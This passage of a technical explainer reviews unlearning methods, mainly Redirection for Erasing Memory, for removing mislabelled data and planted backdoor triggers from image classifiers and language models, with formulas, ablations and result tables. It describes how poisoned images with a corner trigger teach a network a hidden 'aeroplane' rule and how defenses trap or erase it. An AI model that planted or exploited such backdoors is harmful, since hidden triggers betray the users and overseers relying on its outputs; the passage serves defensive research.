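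Two larger models, with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, were trained mostly on web text, plus repeated copies of 5,000 TinyStories documents. Switching off the sinks closed at least half of the gap in loss between the repeated stories and new ones. The models did at least as well on new stories as models that had seen each story only once.

By this measure, up to half of the memorization stayed in the shared neurons, so the separation was much weaker than with wrong labels on CIFAR-10. This is probably because stories resemble the rest of the training text, whereas wrong labels contradict the other training examples. Ghosal and colleagues found that, in ordinary models, removing memorized strings of random tokens (word fragments) after training did less damage than removing memorized stories. Using sinks also reduced general ability more in smaller models. Under a stricter scheme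 in the style of gradient routing, repeated stories updated only the memorization neurons. Models trained this way learned more slowly, and their remaining neurons depended on the ones that were removed.

The mask also has to be the same every time a passage appears. The method still worked when the mask changed randomly in 10% of the repeats, but at 50% it isolated much less. In the larger runs, a hash of the document's text (a number computed from its exact wording) determined the mask, so exact copies got the same one. A copy with one changed word would normally get a different mask, even though a model could memorize almost the same thing from it.

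*FairDropout* (Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2025) applied example-tied neurons to a different problem, spurious correlations, where a model relies on a cue that tends to accompany the label. In CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men, so a model that predicts hair colour can rely on gender and memorize the exceptions. In a first test, accuracy on the group with the lowest accuracy was about 45% with the memorization neurons on and about 80% with them off. The gain over a tuned ordinary model was smaller, 75.6% against 69.1%, and ranged from 2 to 20 points on four other datasets. These figures suggest that removing memorized exceptions helps, but they don't show where the model stores the gender cue, which thousands of images share. Nanfack and Belilovsky also did not test their assumption that the general neurons memorize less.

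### One odd label and 500 marked images

If one CIFAR-10 frog is labeled "ship", then in each pass over the data, the layer's 100 general neurons get one update towards "ship" from this frog and 4,999 updates towards "frog" from the others. Of the layer's 100 memorization neurons, the 20 assigned to this frog are pushed towards "frog" much less, because any other frog activates only about four of them. These 20 neurons therefore learn the "ship" label, and switching off the memorization neurons removes it.

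Now suppose 500 photographs have white pixels in one corner and the label "aeroplane". In each pass, the general neurons get 500 updates that all link white pixels to "aeroplane". No clean photograph has the white pixels, so hardly anything weakens that link. Each memorization neuron is included in the masks of only about 100 of the 500 photographs, so it gets a fifth as many of these updates, and the general neurons learn the rule first. The loss on the marked photographs is then close to zero, which leaves the memorization neurons little to learn from them. Some memorization neurons may also have learned the rule, but switching them off doesn't remove it from the general neurons.

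In the bounds above, every training step on other data counts as forgetting, because no other passage is assumed to have the same answer. That assumption fails for a trigger, because each marked photograph has the same cue and answer as 499 others. Training on those others strengthens the association in the general neurons, where training on other data would normally weaken it. Schoepf and colleagues point out that a network learns the concept of a trigger just as it learns the concept of a stop sign, and that Example-Tied Dropout is built to keep such concepts.

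A language model trained on Wikipedia shows the same division on a much larger scale. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) gave each of about six million articles its own mask of 100 sinks from a pool of 8,000 in each layer. They tested the billion-parameter model with fill-in-the-blank questions, comparing the probability of the right answer with the probabilities of plausible wrong ones. To unlearn an article, they replaced its sinks with those of the most similar other article. The model's performance fell sharply on most facts that appeared only in the removed article, but hardly changed on facts that other articles also contained. The model could still predict a few of the facts unique to the removed article, but so could a model retrained without it.

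This is untraining, which is the right result for a single Wikipedia article but the wrong one for a backdoor.

### Smaller networks and Example-Tied Dropout on the trigger task

Schoepf and colleagues checked this on CIFAR-10 by training networks of several sizes, with and without Example-Tied Dropout. They compared models with the same number of active neurons at test time, when an example-tied network uses only its general neurons. For random label swaps and swapped classes, smaller networks fitted fewer of the wrong labels, and Example-Tied Dropout did much better than an ordinary network of the same size. For the trigger, neither a smaller network nor Example-Tied Dropout made any real difference.

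At half capacity, Example-Tied Dropout raised average healing over the three tasks from 35.3% to 57.0%, while utility fell from 89.9% to 88.0%. The combined score rose from 31.7 to 50.1, slightly above the score for retraining. Healing was very uneven across the tasks. About a tenth of the poisoned photographs actually show aeroplanes, so healing on the trigger task cannot fall much below 10%. If it stayed near 10%, healing on the other two tasks must have averaged about 80%.

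Schoepf and colleagues attribute the lost utility to training the general neurons to work alongside memorization neurons that are missing at test time. The loss was steep in very small networks. Shrinking an ordinary network far enough also prevents it from memorizing random errors, but the smaller network does worse on clean images, and nobody knows in advance which size gives the best compromise. The sparse network that Maini and colleagues tested still fitted 99.8% of its wrong labels, so limiting capacity does not reliably prevent memorization, even of random errors.

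The benefit also depends on how much a model memorizes under ordinary training. Schoepf and colleagues repeated the test on SVHN with a vision transformer, a different type of image model. Even under ordinary training, it had fitted fewer of the irregular errors. The combined score was 51.4 with Example-Tied Dropout and 51.0 without.

Example-Tied Dropout deals with random errors and gradient ascent does better on triggers, so combining them can offset some of each method's failures. Gradient ascent scored 65.8 on a CIFAR-10 model trained with Example-Tied Dropout, compared with 55.5 on an ordinary model.

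### Trapping a backdoor in the last layers

A shared pattern doesn't have to spread through the whole network, though. Wang, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Trap and Replace*, had already confined backdoors to a small part of a classifier without knowing which images were poisoned. They divided the network into a large stem, which turns an image into features, and a small classification head, which turns the features into a label. During training they attached a second head that reconstructs the original image from the stem's features. For each image $x$ in the poisoned training set, the loss is

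$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{clf}}(x) + \lambda_1\big(\|\hat x - x\|_2 + \lambda_2\,\text{TV}(\hat x)\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss, $\hat x$ is the reconstructed image, and $\text{TV}$ penalizes abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels. The constants $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set the relative weights of the terms.

The stem's features have to preserve the car in a marked photograph so that the photograph can be reconstructed from them. This makes it harder for the stem to learn the shortcut of treating any image with the trigger as an aeroplane. The classification head doesn't have to preserve the car, so the shortcut forms there. After training, Wang and colleagues discarded both heads, froze the stem and trained a new classification head from random weights on a small set of clean images.

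Trap and Replace tested ten attacks on CIFAR-10, each with 5,000 poisoned images. The triggers worked on an average of 98.0% of test images under ordinary training and 4.8% with the defense, while clean accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.9%. Clean accuracy fell less on a set of German traffic signs, by about one point, and the average success rate of nine attacks fell from 97.9% to 1.4%. On a twelve-class subset of ImageNet, the average success rate of four attacks fell from 96.2% to 6.2%, and clean accuracy fell by 2.5 points.

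Reconstruction and head replacement were both necessary. When the trigger was a nearly invisible noise pattern, replacing the head of an ordinarily trained network left the attack's success at 99.99%, and adding reconstruction without replacing the head left it at 99.96%. Doing both lowered it to 0.7%. The size of the head also mattered. With a one-layer head, the four attacks tested still succeeded at least 96% of the time, which means that much of the backdoor must have been in the stem. A five-layer head trapped the backdoors, but clean accuracy dropped to between 73% and 78% because the clean set was too small to train a head that large.

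Private masks played no part, since every image passes through both the stem and the classification head. The stem's other tasks kept the trigger out of it. But the method needs clean images (5% of the training set in the CIFAR-10 tests) and a new training run on the poisoned data. The team with the poisoned photographs might have clean images from auditing a random sample, which also includes good photographs, but only if the auditors can see the trigger. Wang and colleagues tested only backdoors, and the head may not collect random label errors in the same way.

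### One mask for all the corrupted images

Schoepf and colleagues showed that memorization neurons can hold a trigger. They kept the layout of Example-Tied Dropout but gave all the corrupted images the same mask from the start of training. The memorization neurons then captured the trigger effectively, and switching them off removed it.

In the example layer, all 500 marked photographs would now share the same 20 memorization neurons, which would get all 500 updates in each pass. Those 20 would be active together only for marked photographs. The network could then predict "aeroplane" from that combination alone, so training would probably do less to make the general neurons detect the white pixels.

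The experiment shows that the memorization neurons have enough capacity for a shared concept, and that the separate random masks keep the concept out of them. Schoepf and colleagues describe this as a demonstration, not an unlearning method. The masks have to exist before training, when nobody knows which images are corrupted, and a team that did know would leave those images out. If images share a mask from the start, its neurons can also learn useful things those images have in common, and switching the neurons off removes that knowledge too.

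Grouping data in advance is more realistic when the groups are based on where the data came from. In a second test of their language model design, Ghosal and colleagues assigned sinks to larger sets of text on related topics, and they could switch off the Harry Potter books together.

Schoepf and colleagues suggest an untested compromise. A developer could keep the known corrupted images in the training data and give them all one mask, in the hope that its neurons would also learn undiscovered images of the same kind. However, the undiscovered images would still have random masks. If an audit had found 100 of the 500 marked photographs, the other 400 would still train the general neurons on the trigger in every pass. REM introduces the shared mask only after training, when the team has a forget set to assign it to.

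## How does Redirection for Erasing Memory move corruption into added neurons?

The classifier has already learned the corruption by the time the team has a forget set, and a shared mask alone would not move it. REM therefore first removes the corruption from the base model, then lets the network relearn it in neurons that the team will discard.

Take again the 1,000 photographs with white pixels and the label "aeroplane", of which the audit has found 100. REM then takes four steps:

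1. Add neurons with random weights to the layers of the trained classifier.
2. Train the base model away from the labels of the 100 found photographs, without using the retain set, until it gives fewer than a fifth of them those labels.
3. Train the base model and the added neurons together on all 50,000 photographs, with masks that steer the corruption into the added neurons. During this training, keep pushing the base model away from the labels of the 100.
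4. Discard the added neurons.

Steps 2 and 3 alternate over several epochs (passes over the data), so if repair brings some of the trigger back into the base model, the next round of removal can take it out again. Schoepf and colleagues allowed at most 10 epochs of unlearning, compared with 40 for the original training.

### Adding neurons to a finished network

REM can start from a base model trained by any standard procedure, which is its main practical difference from Example-Tied Dropout. In the convolutional network used for CIFAR-10, REM adds filters to each convolutional layer, and each filter counts as one neuron. In the vision transformer, it adds neurons before and after the feed-forward layer of each block. The method doesn't require a particular layout for the added neurons. Schoepf and colleagues copied the layout of Example-Tied Dropout to compare the two methods directly.

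In the paper's main experiments, the base model has half the neurons of a full-size network, and the added part supplies the other half. For example, a layer might have 100 base neurons and 100 added ones. The added neurons are untrained at this point, and with all of them switched off, the classifier gives the same answers as before.

### Removing the trigger without the retain set

Step 2 changes only the base model and uses only the 100 found photographs, so the 900 missed ones cannot reinforce the trigger. Accuracy on ordinary photographs drops, so step 3 has to restore it.

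The step ends when the base model's accuracy on the forget set's corrupted labels falls below a threshold $\gamma = 0.2$. Schoepf and colleagues took this rule from Potion, where forgetting tended to happen suddenly and the exact threshold mattered little. They advise setting the threshold above chance (10% for ten classes) and below a working model's accuracy.

Any unlearning method that doesn't need the retain set could carry out this step, but REM would share that method's faults. Potion did too much damage when the corruption was irregular. That left gradient ascent and Negative Preference Optimization (NPO), and Schoepf and colleagues chose NPO because it had been better at restoring what language models knew before they were corrupted.

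### Negative Preference Optimization

Gradient ascent has trouble knowing when to stop. Let $p$ be the probability that the model gives the label (or, in a language model, the next word) that it is supposed to forget. Gradient ascent lowers $\log p$, and

$$\nabla \log p = \frac{1}{p}\,\nabla p.$$

The factor $1/p$ is 2 when $p$ is 0.5 and 1,000 when $p$ is 0.001, so the examples that the model has already forgotten get the most weight. In *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue that this factor is the main cause of the damage that gradient ascent does to language models. They ran gradient ascent on Meta's Llama-2-7B and compared the direction of each update with the direction that would improve the model on other data. The harm to performance on other data followed much the same course as the forgetting and was about as large. It was worst in the layers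 near the input, excluding the input embedding. When they multiplied each word's term by a power of $p$ to counteract the factor, the harm became much smaller than the forgetting.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, describe the same failure in terms of how fast the weights move. The gradient does not shrink once the model has forgotten an example, so each further step moves the weights by about the same amount. They proved that gradient ascent on a simple logistic classifier moves the weights away from their starting values in proportion to the number of steps. In language models, general ability soon drops to almost nothing and the output turns to gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse.

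Their remedy comes from Direct Preference Optimization, a way of training language models on pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected. A forget set supplies only rejected answers, so they dropped the preferred half of the formula. What remains is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{p}{p_{\text{ref}}}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right],$$

where $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability that the model gave the same answer before unlearning, $\beta$ is a positive constant, and the average runs over the forget set. Training makes this loss as small as possible, which means making $p$ small. The loss cannot go below zero, whereas $\log p$ has no lower limit. Without the 1 inside the logarithm, the formula would be gradient ascent again, up to constants, and it also turns into gradient ascent as $\beta$ approaches zero.

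The gradient of the NPO loss is the gradient of $\log p$ multiplied by a weight,

$$W = \frac{2\,p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta} + p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}.$$

The weight is 1 at the start, when $p = p_{\text{ref}}$, and close to 0 once $p$ is far below $p_{\text{ref}}$, so forgotten examples have almost no further effect on training. In the same logistic setting, the distance from the starting weights now grows only logarithmically with the number of steps.

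Zhang and colleagues also tested NPO on TOFU, a benchmark in which a language model learns facts about 200 invented authors and then has to forget some of them. When the model had to forget a tenth of the authors, NPO combined with ordinary training on the rest was the only method that largely kept the model's general ability and passed a statistical test of whether it resembled a retrained model. The resulting model answered questions about the forgotten authors in fluent sentences with wrong facts, much as a model that had never read about them would.

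### From a ratio of probabilities to a ratio of losses

An image classifier also produces probabilities, so REM could have used this formula as it stands. Schoepf and colleagues instead replaced the ratio of probabilities with a ratio of cross-entropy losses. For one image, the cross-entropy loss is $L = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability of the label in the dataset. Write $L_{\text{ref}}$ for the loss at the starting weights and $r = L / L_{\text{ref}}$ for the ratio. Both terms of REM's objective have the form

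$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-t}}.$$

They kept $\beta$ at 1 throughout. In that case $\sigma(-\log r) = 1/(1 + r)$, and the whole expression is just $-2\log(1 + r)$.

A loss rises when a probability falls, so the direction is now reversed. NPO makes its logarithm smaller in order to forget, but REM's removal step has to make $\log(1 + r)$ larger. The strength of the push follows from the derivative with respect to the loss:

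$$\frac{\partial}{\partial L}\, 2\log\left(1 + \frac{L}{L_{\text{ref}}}\right) = \frac{2}{L_{\text{ref}} + L}.$$

Gradient ascent simply raises $L$, so its derivative is 1 however large the loss has become. REM's derivative shrinks as $L$ grows.

A classifier computes a score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities. Gradient ascent pushes down the score of the wrong label with a force of $1 - p$, and the other two methods multiply that force by their own weights. The table shows the force from a single image that the original model labelled "aeroplane" with 99% confidence, with $\beta = 1$.

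| Current probability of "aeroplane" | Gradient ascent | NPO with probabilities | REM's version with losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.34 | 1.42 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.17 | 0.78 |
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.43 |
| 0.01% | 1.00 | 0.0002 | 0.22 |

Gradient ascent pushes gently at first and hardest on images the model has already forgotten, by which point NPO's push has almost vanished. REM's version falls between the two. Its push starts strong, because the original model's loss on a memorized image is tiny and this makes the ratio very sensitive, and then fades slowly. At a probability of 0.01%, it is still about a thousand times as strong as NPO's. Because $\log(1 + r)$ has no upper limit, REM's version also lacks the floor that made NPO's loss safe to minimise for a long time.

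REM therefore probably depends on its threshold more than a faithful copy of NPO would. With the threshold, step 2 usually stops before the differences in the lower rows of the table matter much. This may be why the adapted NPO scored only slightly better than gradient ascent when used alone on CIFAR-10 (56.4 against 55.5). The fading should be more useful in step 3, where the push continues alongside the repair.

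### Opposite pulls on the same photograph

Step 3 uses two loss ratios. Let $r_{\text{all}}$ be the ratio for the whole network, base model and added neurons together, on the full training set. Let $r_f$ be the ratio for the base model alone on the forget set. Leaving out the averages over images, training should make the following quantity as small as possible:

$$2\log(1 + r_{\text{all}}) \;-\; 2\log(1 + r_f).$$

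Each update lowers the whole network's loss on all 50,000 photographs, with their labels as given, and raises the base model's loss on the 100 corrupted ones that were found. Schoepf and colleagues call their formula for this a loss, which is normally minimised, but they print it with both signs reversed. Minimising it as printed would make the network worse on its training data and teach the base model the corrupted labels, so the formula only makes sense as a quantity to maximise. Their formula for step 2 has its sign set in the same way.

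Redirection for Erasing Memory compares this objective to Direct Preference Optimization. The training data replace the preferred answers and the forget set replaces the rejected ones, but each half of the objective applies to a different network.

The first term includes the 100 found photographs, with labels the team knows are wrong, because the redirection depends on them. For each photograph, the first term trains the whole network to answer "aeroplane", while the second trains the base model, on its own, not to give that answer. The network can satisfy both terms only if the added neurons supply the answer.

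The 900 missed photographs appear only in the first term, so nothing in the formula directly stops the base model from learning their labels again. If the photographs contain a trigger, the second term indirectly limits this relearning somewhat, as gradient ascent does, because it weakens an association that all 1,000 photographs share. Random label errors have no such shared association, so the second term doesn't limit their relearning.

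The clean photographs also appear only in the first term. Training on them repairs the damage from step 2.

The logarithm in the first term also seems helpful, because it should make the network relearn the trigger more slowly, relative to the repair, than it would in ordinary training. Suppose that the base model has just forgotten the trigger, so that a missed photograph has a loss of 4.6 (a 1% probability of "aeroplane"), while a typical clean photograph has a loss of 0.1, both now and at the start. In ordinary fine-tuning, the gradient on the label's score would be about ten times as large for the missed photograph as for the clean one. In REM, if the ratio is calculated image by image, the weight $2/(L_{\text{ref}} + L)$ makes the missed photograph's gradient less than half as large as the clean one's.

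### One mask for the forget set

Every image passes through the whole base model, and a mask determines which added neurons are active for that image. Each image in the retain set gets its own random mask, as in Example-Tied Dropout, while all images in the forget set share one random mask. Each mask activates 20% of the added neurons, or 20 of the 100 in the example layer.

The 20 neurons in the shared mask therefore take part whenever the network trains on a found photograph. Schoepf and colleagues expect this path to learn the corruption strongly and become a "channel" for it (a conduit, not a convolutional filter).

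The channel could also learn to recognise the cars, frogs and ships in the found photographs, and discarding it would then hurt the classifier. This was a drawback of giving corrupted images a shared mask from the start of training. Schoepf and colleagues argue that it matters much less after training, because the network learns through whichever changes are easiest. The base model already contains the features that distinguish a frog from a ship, and reusing them is easier than building new ones in neurons with random weights. The trigger is easier to learn in the added neurons, because step 2 has just weakened it in the base model and the second term of the objective opposes its return there.

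The random masks also help, because knowledge shared by many clean photographs gets about five times as many updates in a base neuron as in an added one.

The argument is weaker for knowledge that step 2 damaged. The base model no longer fully contains that knowledge, and the first term measures the loss of the whole network, so the repair doesn't have to happen in the base model. Some of the repaired knowledge could end up in the added neurons and disappear with them in step 4. Experiments are needed to determine how much is lost this way, which would show up as lower accuracy on clean test images.

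### How much of the channel a missed photograph reaches

Nobody knows which 900 photographs the audit missed, so REM gives them random masks like any clean photograph. They reach the channel only where their masks happen to overlap with it. If a layer has $M$ added neurons and each mask activates $k$ of them, two independent masks share on average

$$k \cdot \frac{k}{M} = 20 \cdot \frac{20}{100} = 4$$

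neurons. A missed photograph therefore reaches 4 of the 20 channel neurons, or a fifth of the channel. The overlap varies from image to image, but not by much. In a layer of this size, fewer than one missed photograph in a thousand would reach even half of the channel, and about one in 150 would not reach it at all.

The four neurons have learned from the found photographs to respond to white pixels, so they push the prediction on the missed photograph towards "aeroplane". This lowers the loss on that photograph, which weakens the training signal for the base model to relearn the trigger. The other 16 active neurons may also learn some of the trigger, but this does no harm because step 4 removes them along with the channel. Any part of the label that these 20 neurons don't account for still produces an error that trains the base model.

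In one pass over a training set with 1,000 marked photographs, a channel neuron gets all the found ones and a fifth of the missed ones, for a total of $1000\,[\alpha + 0.2(1 - \alpha)]$, where $\alpha$ is the discovery rate.

| Discovery rate | Each channel neuron | Each other added neuron | Each base neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 280 | 180 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 600 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 920 | 20 | 1,000 |

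At a discovery rate of 90%, the channel receives nearly as many marked photographs as the base model. At 10%, it receives little more than a quarter as many as the base model and only about 1.5 times as many as the other added neurons, so it hardly works as a channel. Under Example-Tied Dropout, each memorization neuron would receive 200 marked photographs, and the base model learned the trigger first under that method. REM's remaining advantage at low discovery rates must come largely from removing the trigger, both in step 2 and in the second term of step 3.

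At any discovery rate, a trigger could also let the network learn to answer "aeroplane" whenever all 20 channel neurons are active together, whatever the image shows. The channel might then never learn to detect white pixels, and it would have little effect on a missed photograph, which activates only four of the 20. The missed photographs that pass through the channel neurons counteract this shortcut, because only the pixels predict their label.

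Larger masks would increase the overlap equally for clean and missed photographs. If every mask activated half of the added neurons, a missed photograph and a clean frog would each reach half of the channel on average, so the channel would be less specific to the corruption. If every mask activated all of the added neurons, the masks would not separate the images at all.

Schoepf and colleagues also tried smaller masks, with 5% of the added neurons active, and report that the results did not vary greatly. In the example layer, the channel would then consist of five neurons, and about 77% of the missed photographs would share none of them. Those photographs could still share neurons with the channel in other layers that have masks. Still, if REM works about as well with so little overlap, the overlap cannot be the main reason it works. This again suggests that the main reason is the removal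 of the trigger from the base model.

To measure how much the random masks hurt performance, Redirection for Erasing Memory tests a version called REM (ideal), in which every corrupted image, found or not, gets the shared mask. Each channel neuron is then trained on all 1,000 marked photographs at any discovery rate. A real team could not do this without knowing which photographs it had missed, but the results give an upper limit on what better masks alone could achieve.

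The masks are also binary and fixed, so each neuron stays either fully on or fully off for a given image. Schoepf and colleagues name this as a limitation and suggest softer masks that would let the added part organise itself, but they do not specify a design. One option would be to let each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1 and adjust it during training. A corrupted photograph that nobody had identified would start with weak connections to the channel. Because the channel already predicts its label well, strengthening those connections would lower its loss, so training would move its mask towards the shared one.

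Clean photographs could also come to rely on the channel, though. Genuine aeroplanes have the same label as the marked photographs, so a channel that pushes towards "aeroplane" would lower their loss too. If many did rely on it, discarding the channel would make the classifier worse at recognising aeroplanes. A fixed random mask at least limits how much any clean image can rely on the channel.

### Starting from a model trained with Example-Tied Dropout

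The overlap matters only if the missed examples have something in common with the found ones. With random label errors, the channel can learn the 100 wrong labels that the audit found, but this doesn't help it predict the 900 others. Each of those has its own random mask, whose neurons could in principle memorize the wrong label, as they do in Example-Tied Dropout. But REM's base model has usually memorized many of these labels before unlearning begins, and step 2 targets only the found ones. Step 2 may also weaken the memorization of some others, but where the base model still confidently predicts a wrong label, the loss is already low, so step 3 is unlikely to store that label elsewhere.

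A variant of REM avoids much of this by starting from a model trained with Example-Tied Dropout, whose general neurons have memorized far fewer random errors. It skips the expansion in step 1 because the network already has memorization neurons to redirect the corruption into. Images in the retain set keep their masks from training, while a new, shared mask replaces the individual masks of images in the forget set. The rest of the algorithm is unchanged.

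When unlearning starts in this variant, the channel's neurons have already memorized details of the many images whose masks include them, and step 4 discards those details too. The variant is also less convenient than plain REM, because the developer must have chosen Example-Tied Dropout before training the model. Schoepf and colleagues found that it improves on plain REM where regularity and discovery rate are both low, but Example-Tied Dropout itself reduces the model's utility.

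## How well does redirection repair a classifier, and what does it cost in retained performance?

The experiments show almost no sign that REM loses knowledge by rebuilding it in the added neurons, which are then removed. After REM, a classifier is as accurate on clean photographs as a retrained one. The amount of corruption REM repairs varies far more. It removes a backdoor almost completely even when the audit has found only a tenth of the poisoned photographs, but it barely helps with swapped class labels at that discovery rate.

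Schoepf and colleagues ran their main tests on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9 and on SVHN with a vision transformer, corrupting 1,000 training images each time and using three random seeds. The score is healing times utility, divided by 100. Healing is measured over all 1,000 corrupted images, whether or not they had been found. A method scores badly if it leaves the corruption in place or badly damages the network. The table shows averages over all thirty combinations of task and discovery rate, for base models at half capacity.

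| Method | Healing, CIFAR-10 | Utility, CIFAR-10 | Score, CIFAR-10 | Score, SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 | 73.3 |
| REM on a model trained with Example-Tied Dropout | 83.3 | 88.1 | 73.2 | 72.8 |
| Negative Preference Optimization | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 | 65.6 |
| Gradient ascent | 64.0 | 87.0 | 55.5 | 67.1 |
| Retraining on the retain set | 53.6 | 90.5 | 48.5 | 56.4 |
| No unlearning | 35.3 | 89.9 | 31.7 | 51.0 |

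REM's lead is much smaller on SVHN, where the transformer had fitted fewer of the irregular errors, so there was less to repair. REM still scores six points higher than gradient ascent, the next best method on that dataset.

### Accuracy on clean photographs

On CIFAR-10, utility was 89.9% before unlearning and 90.5% after REM, the same as after retraining. The small rise makes sense, since a network that stops confusing two classes should also do better on new photographs. SCRUB had the highest utility, 90.7%. REM raised the transformer's utility from 85.9% to 86.5%, compared with 86.3% after retraining.

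Negative Preference Optimization on its own lowered utility to 87.6%, which gives an idea of how much damage from REM's removal step the repair step has to undo. Discarding the added neurons doesn't seem to reduce utility. Schoepf and colleagues also tested a version that replaces redirection with ordinary fine-tuning on the retain set, and its utility was 90.4%. Full REM's utility was no lower than that, although it should have been if useful knowledge were moving into the added neurons.

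The variant that starts from Example-Tied Dropout heals two points more but loses accuracy, with a utility of only about 88%. A model trained with Example-Tied Dropout has the same utility before any unlearning, so the loss comes from the original training. The variant's results also vary less across the thirty combinations, with a standard error half as large.

One class could still get much worse with little change in average accuracy. CIFAR-10 has ten equally common classes, so if the repaired classifier became five points worse at recognising real aeroplanes, its utility would drop by only half a point. A side effect seems most likely in the aeroplane class because that is the trigger's target label.

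### Results for each kind of corruption

The average of 73.4 combines three very different results on CIFAR-10.

| Corruption | No unlearning | 10% found | 50% found | 100% found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 13.4 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Two classes swapped | 36.8 | 41.4 | 62.6 | 74.3 |
| Random label swaps | 45.0 | 58.0 | 68.3 | 77.2 |

The discovery rate makes no difference to REM's results on the trigger task. This is REM's clearest success, because at the lowest rate the network trains on 900 undiscovered poisoned photographs during the repair and still ends up without the backdoor. Newatia and colleagues write that existing methods degrade rapidly when the discovery rate falls below 80%, but REM does not on this task.

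The trigger scores are oddly high, though. A score of 89 with a utility of about 90.5% implies healing of about 98%. Most of the poisoned photographs never had a correct label in training, so a network free of the backdoor should get roughly 90% of them right, about the same as for new photographs. The reason for the difference is unclear. It gives little reason to doubt that the backdoor was removed, but the trigger scores may be several points too high compared with those for the other two tasks.

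Redirection repairs random label errors better than its design would suggest. With 10% of them found, the score rises from 45 to 58, and the network gets about 140 more of the 1,000 photographs right. The audit found only 100, and the half-size network already classified about half of those correctly, so roughly 90 or more of the repaired photographs must be ones the audit missed. Perhaps the removal step damages the base model enough to weaken its memory of other wrong labels, and the random masks then let the added neurons learn some of those labels during the repair, much as in Example-Tied Dropout.

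Nothing similar happens with swapped classes. At the same discovery rate, the network gets only about 50 more photographs right, and all of these could be among the 100 that were found. Missed swaps seem to be the worst case for REM. They are alike enough to reinforce one another in the base model, but they share no single feature, such as white pixels, that the removal step could erase.

Even when the audit finds everything, REM falls slightly short of the reference model, which is trained without any corrupted data. The reference model should classify about 90% of the randomly mislabelled photographs correctly, for a score of about 82, while REM scores 77. Retraining after a complete audit produces exactly this reference model. If we assume that retraining corrects the errors found and leaves the others unchanged, a rough estimate is that it overtakes REM on random errors once the audit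 has found about 80% of them. Retraining is therefore probably the better choice for a team with a nearly complete list of scattered label errors and enough compute.

Better masks would not close much of the gap on average. Schoepf and colleagues plot REM beside REM (ideal), which gives every corrupted image the shared mask, and report that REM comes close to it, though they don't print the ideal run's score. They also name imperfect masking as the main limitation on REM's performance. If both claims are true, much of the remaining shortfall must come from something that perfect masks don't fix. The most likely source is the removal step, since even the ideal run can only push the base model away from the labels that the audit has found.

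### How much of the improvement comes from redirection

Schoepf and colleagues followed one run on the trigger task through each epoch of unlearning, with half of the poisoned photographs found. The base model initially gave 99% of the poisoned photographs their corrupted labels. By the end, it did so for about 10%, roughly the share that really show aeroplanes. With the added neurons switched on, the network still produced the corrupted labels, so those labels had come to depend on the added neurons, as intended.

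That trace doesn't show whether the base model would have relearned the trigger without them. The ablations, in which Schoepf and colleagues removed parts of the method, are better evidence of this.

| Version | Healing | Utility | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full REM | 81.2 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| Without the continued push on the base model during repair | 78.9 | 90.6 | 71.4 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set instead of redirection | 77.3 | 90.4 | 69.8 |
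| Neither (Negative Preference Optimization alone) | 64.8 | 87.6 | 56.4 |

The REM paper's table supports a weaker claim than its conclusion that redirection is essential. REM beats Negative Preference Optimization by 17 points, and 13 of those remain when ordinary fine-tuning replaces redirection. Most of the improvement seems to come from repairing the network while continuing to push the base model away from the known bad labels. Redirection adds another 3.6 points, or 4.5 in networks trained with Example-Tied Dropout. The standard errors on the two versions without that dropout are 1.4 and 1.9, but they mostly reflect differences among the thirty tasks, so the uncertainty about the gap is probably smaller.

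In the version without redirection, the trigger also can't have returned at more than about one of the ten discovery rates, unless the other tasks improved. Its return at any one rate would lower the average by about 2.5 points.

Removing the continued push instead leaves the trigger score at 89 for every discovery rate. The objective then does nothing to oppose the trigger while the network trains on all 1,000 poisoned photographs, so only the earlier removal and the added neurons protect against it, and they are enough. This is the best evidence in the ablations that redirection contributes to the repair. For triggers, either redirection or the continued push seems nearly sufficient on its own.

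The continued push matters more for irregular corruption. When every error has been found, it raises the score from 72.2 to 77.2 for random errors and from 68.5 to 74.3 for swapped classes. But when only 10% of the swapped labels have been found, it lowers the score from 52.0 to 41.4. Schoepf and colleagues suggest that the push is noisier with fewer examples. In networks trained with Example-Tied Dropout, leaving out the push made almost no difference (73.7 against 73.2).

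### Results for a full-size network

In their ICLR slides, Schoepf and colleagues describe REM as the first unlearning method "to perform strongly" across the full range of discovery rates and regularities. In the paper, they call it a safe choice in practice because it never breaks down suddenly. The main results behind these claims come from base models at half capacity, and the capacity matters a good deal on CIFAR-10.

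| Base model | Healing before | Healing after REM | Utility before | Utility after REM | Score after REM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half capacity | 35.3 | 81.2 | 89.9 | 90.5 | 73.4 |
| Full capacity | 15.2 | 65.4 | 90.9 | 91.3 | 59.7 |

The full-capacity result appears only in the appendix. REM adds slightly more healing at full capacity (50 points, against 46 in the headline result), but it starts from a much lower score because the larger network has memorized more of the wrong labels. Of the 81 points of healing in the headline result, 20 were present before REM was applied because the network was small. A team with a finished classifier can't go back and train a smaller one, so the full-capacity score is probably the better guide to what REM would achieve on a convolutional network.

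REM still leads the other methods at full capacity, where Negative Preference Optimization scores 47.2, gradient ascent 44.2 and retraining 40.4. But REM's results are less even, with a standard error of 3.0 instead of 1.4. If its trigger score stays at about 89, the other two tasks must average about 45, compared with 65 at half capacity. That would leave large parts of the map poorly repaired.

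It is also unclear how large the added part was in this run, because the base model was already at full capacity. In the other CIFAR-10 runs, the added part makes up the difference between the base model and full capacity.

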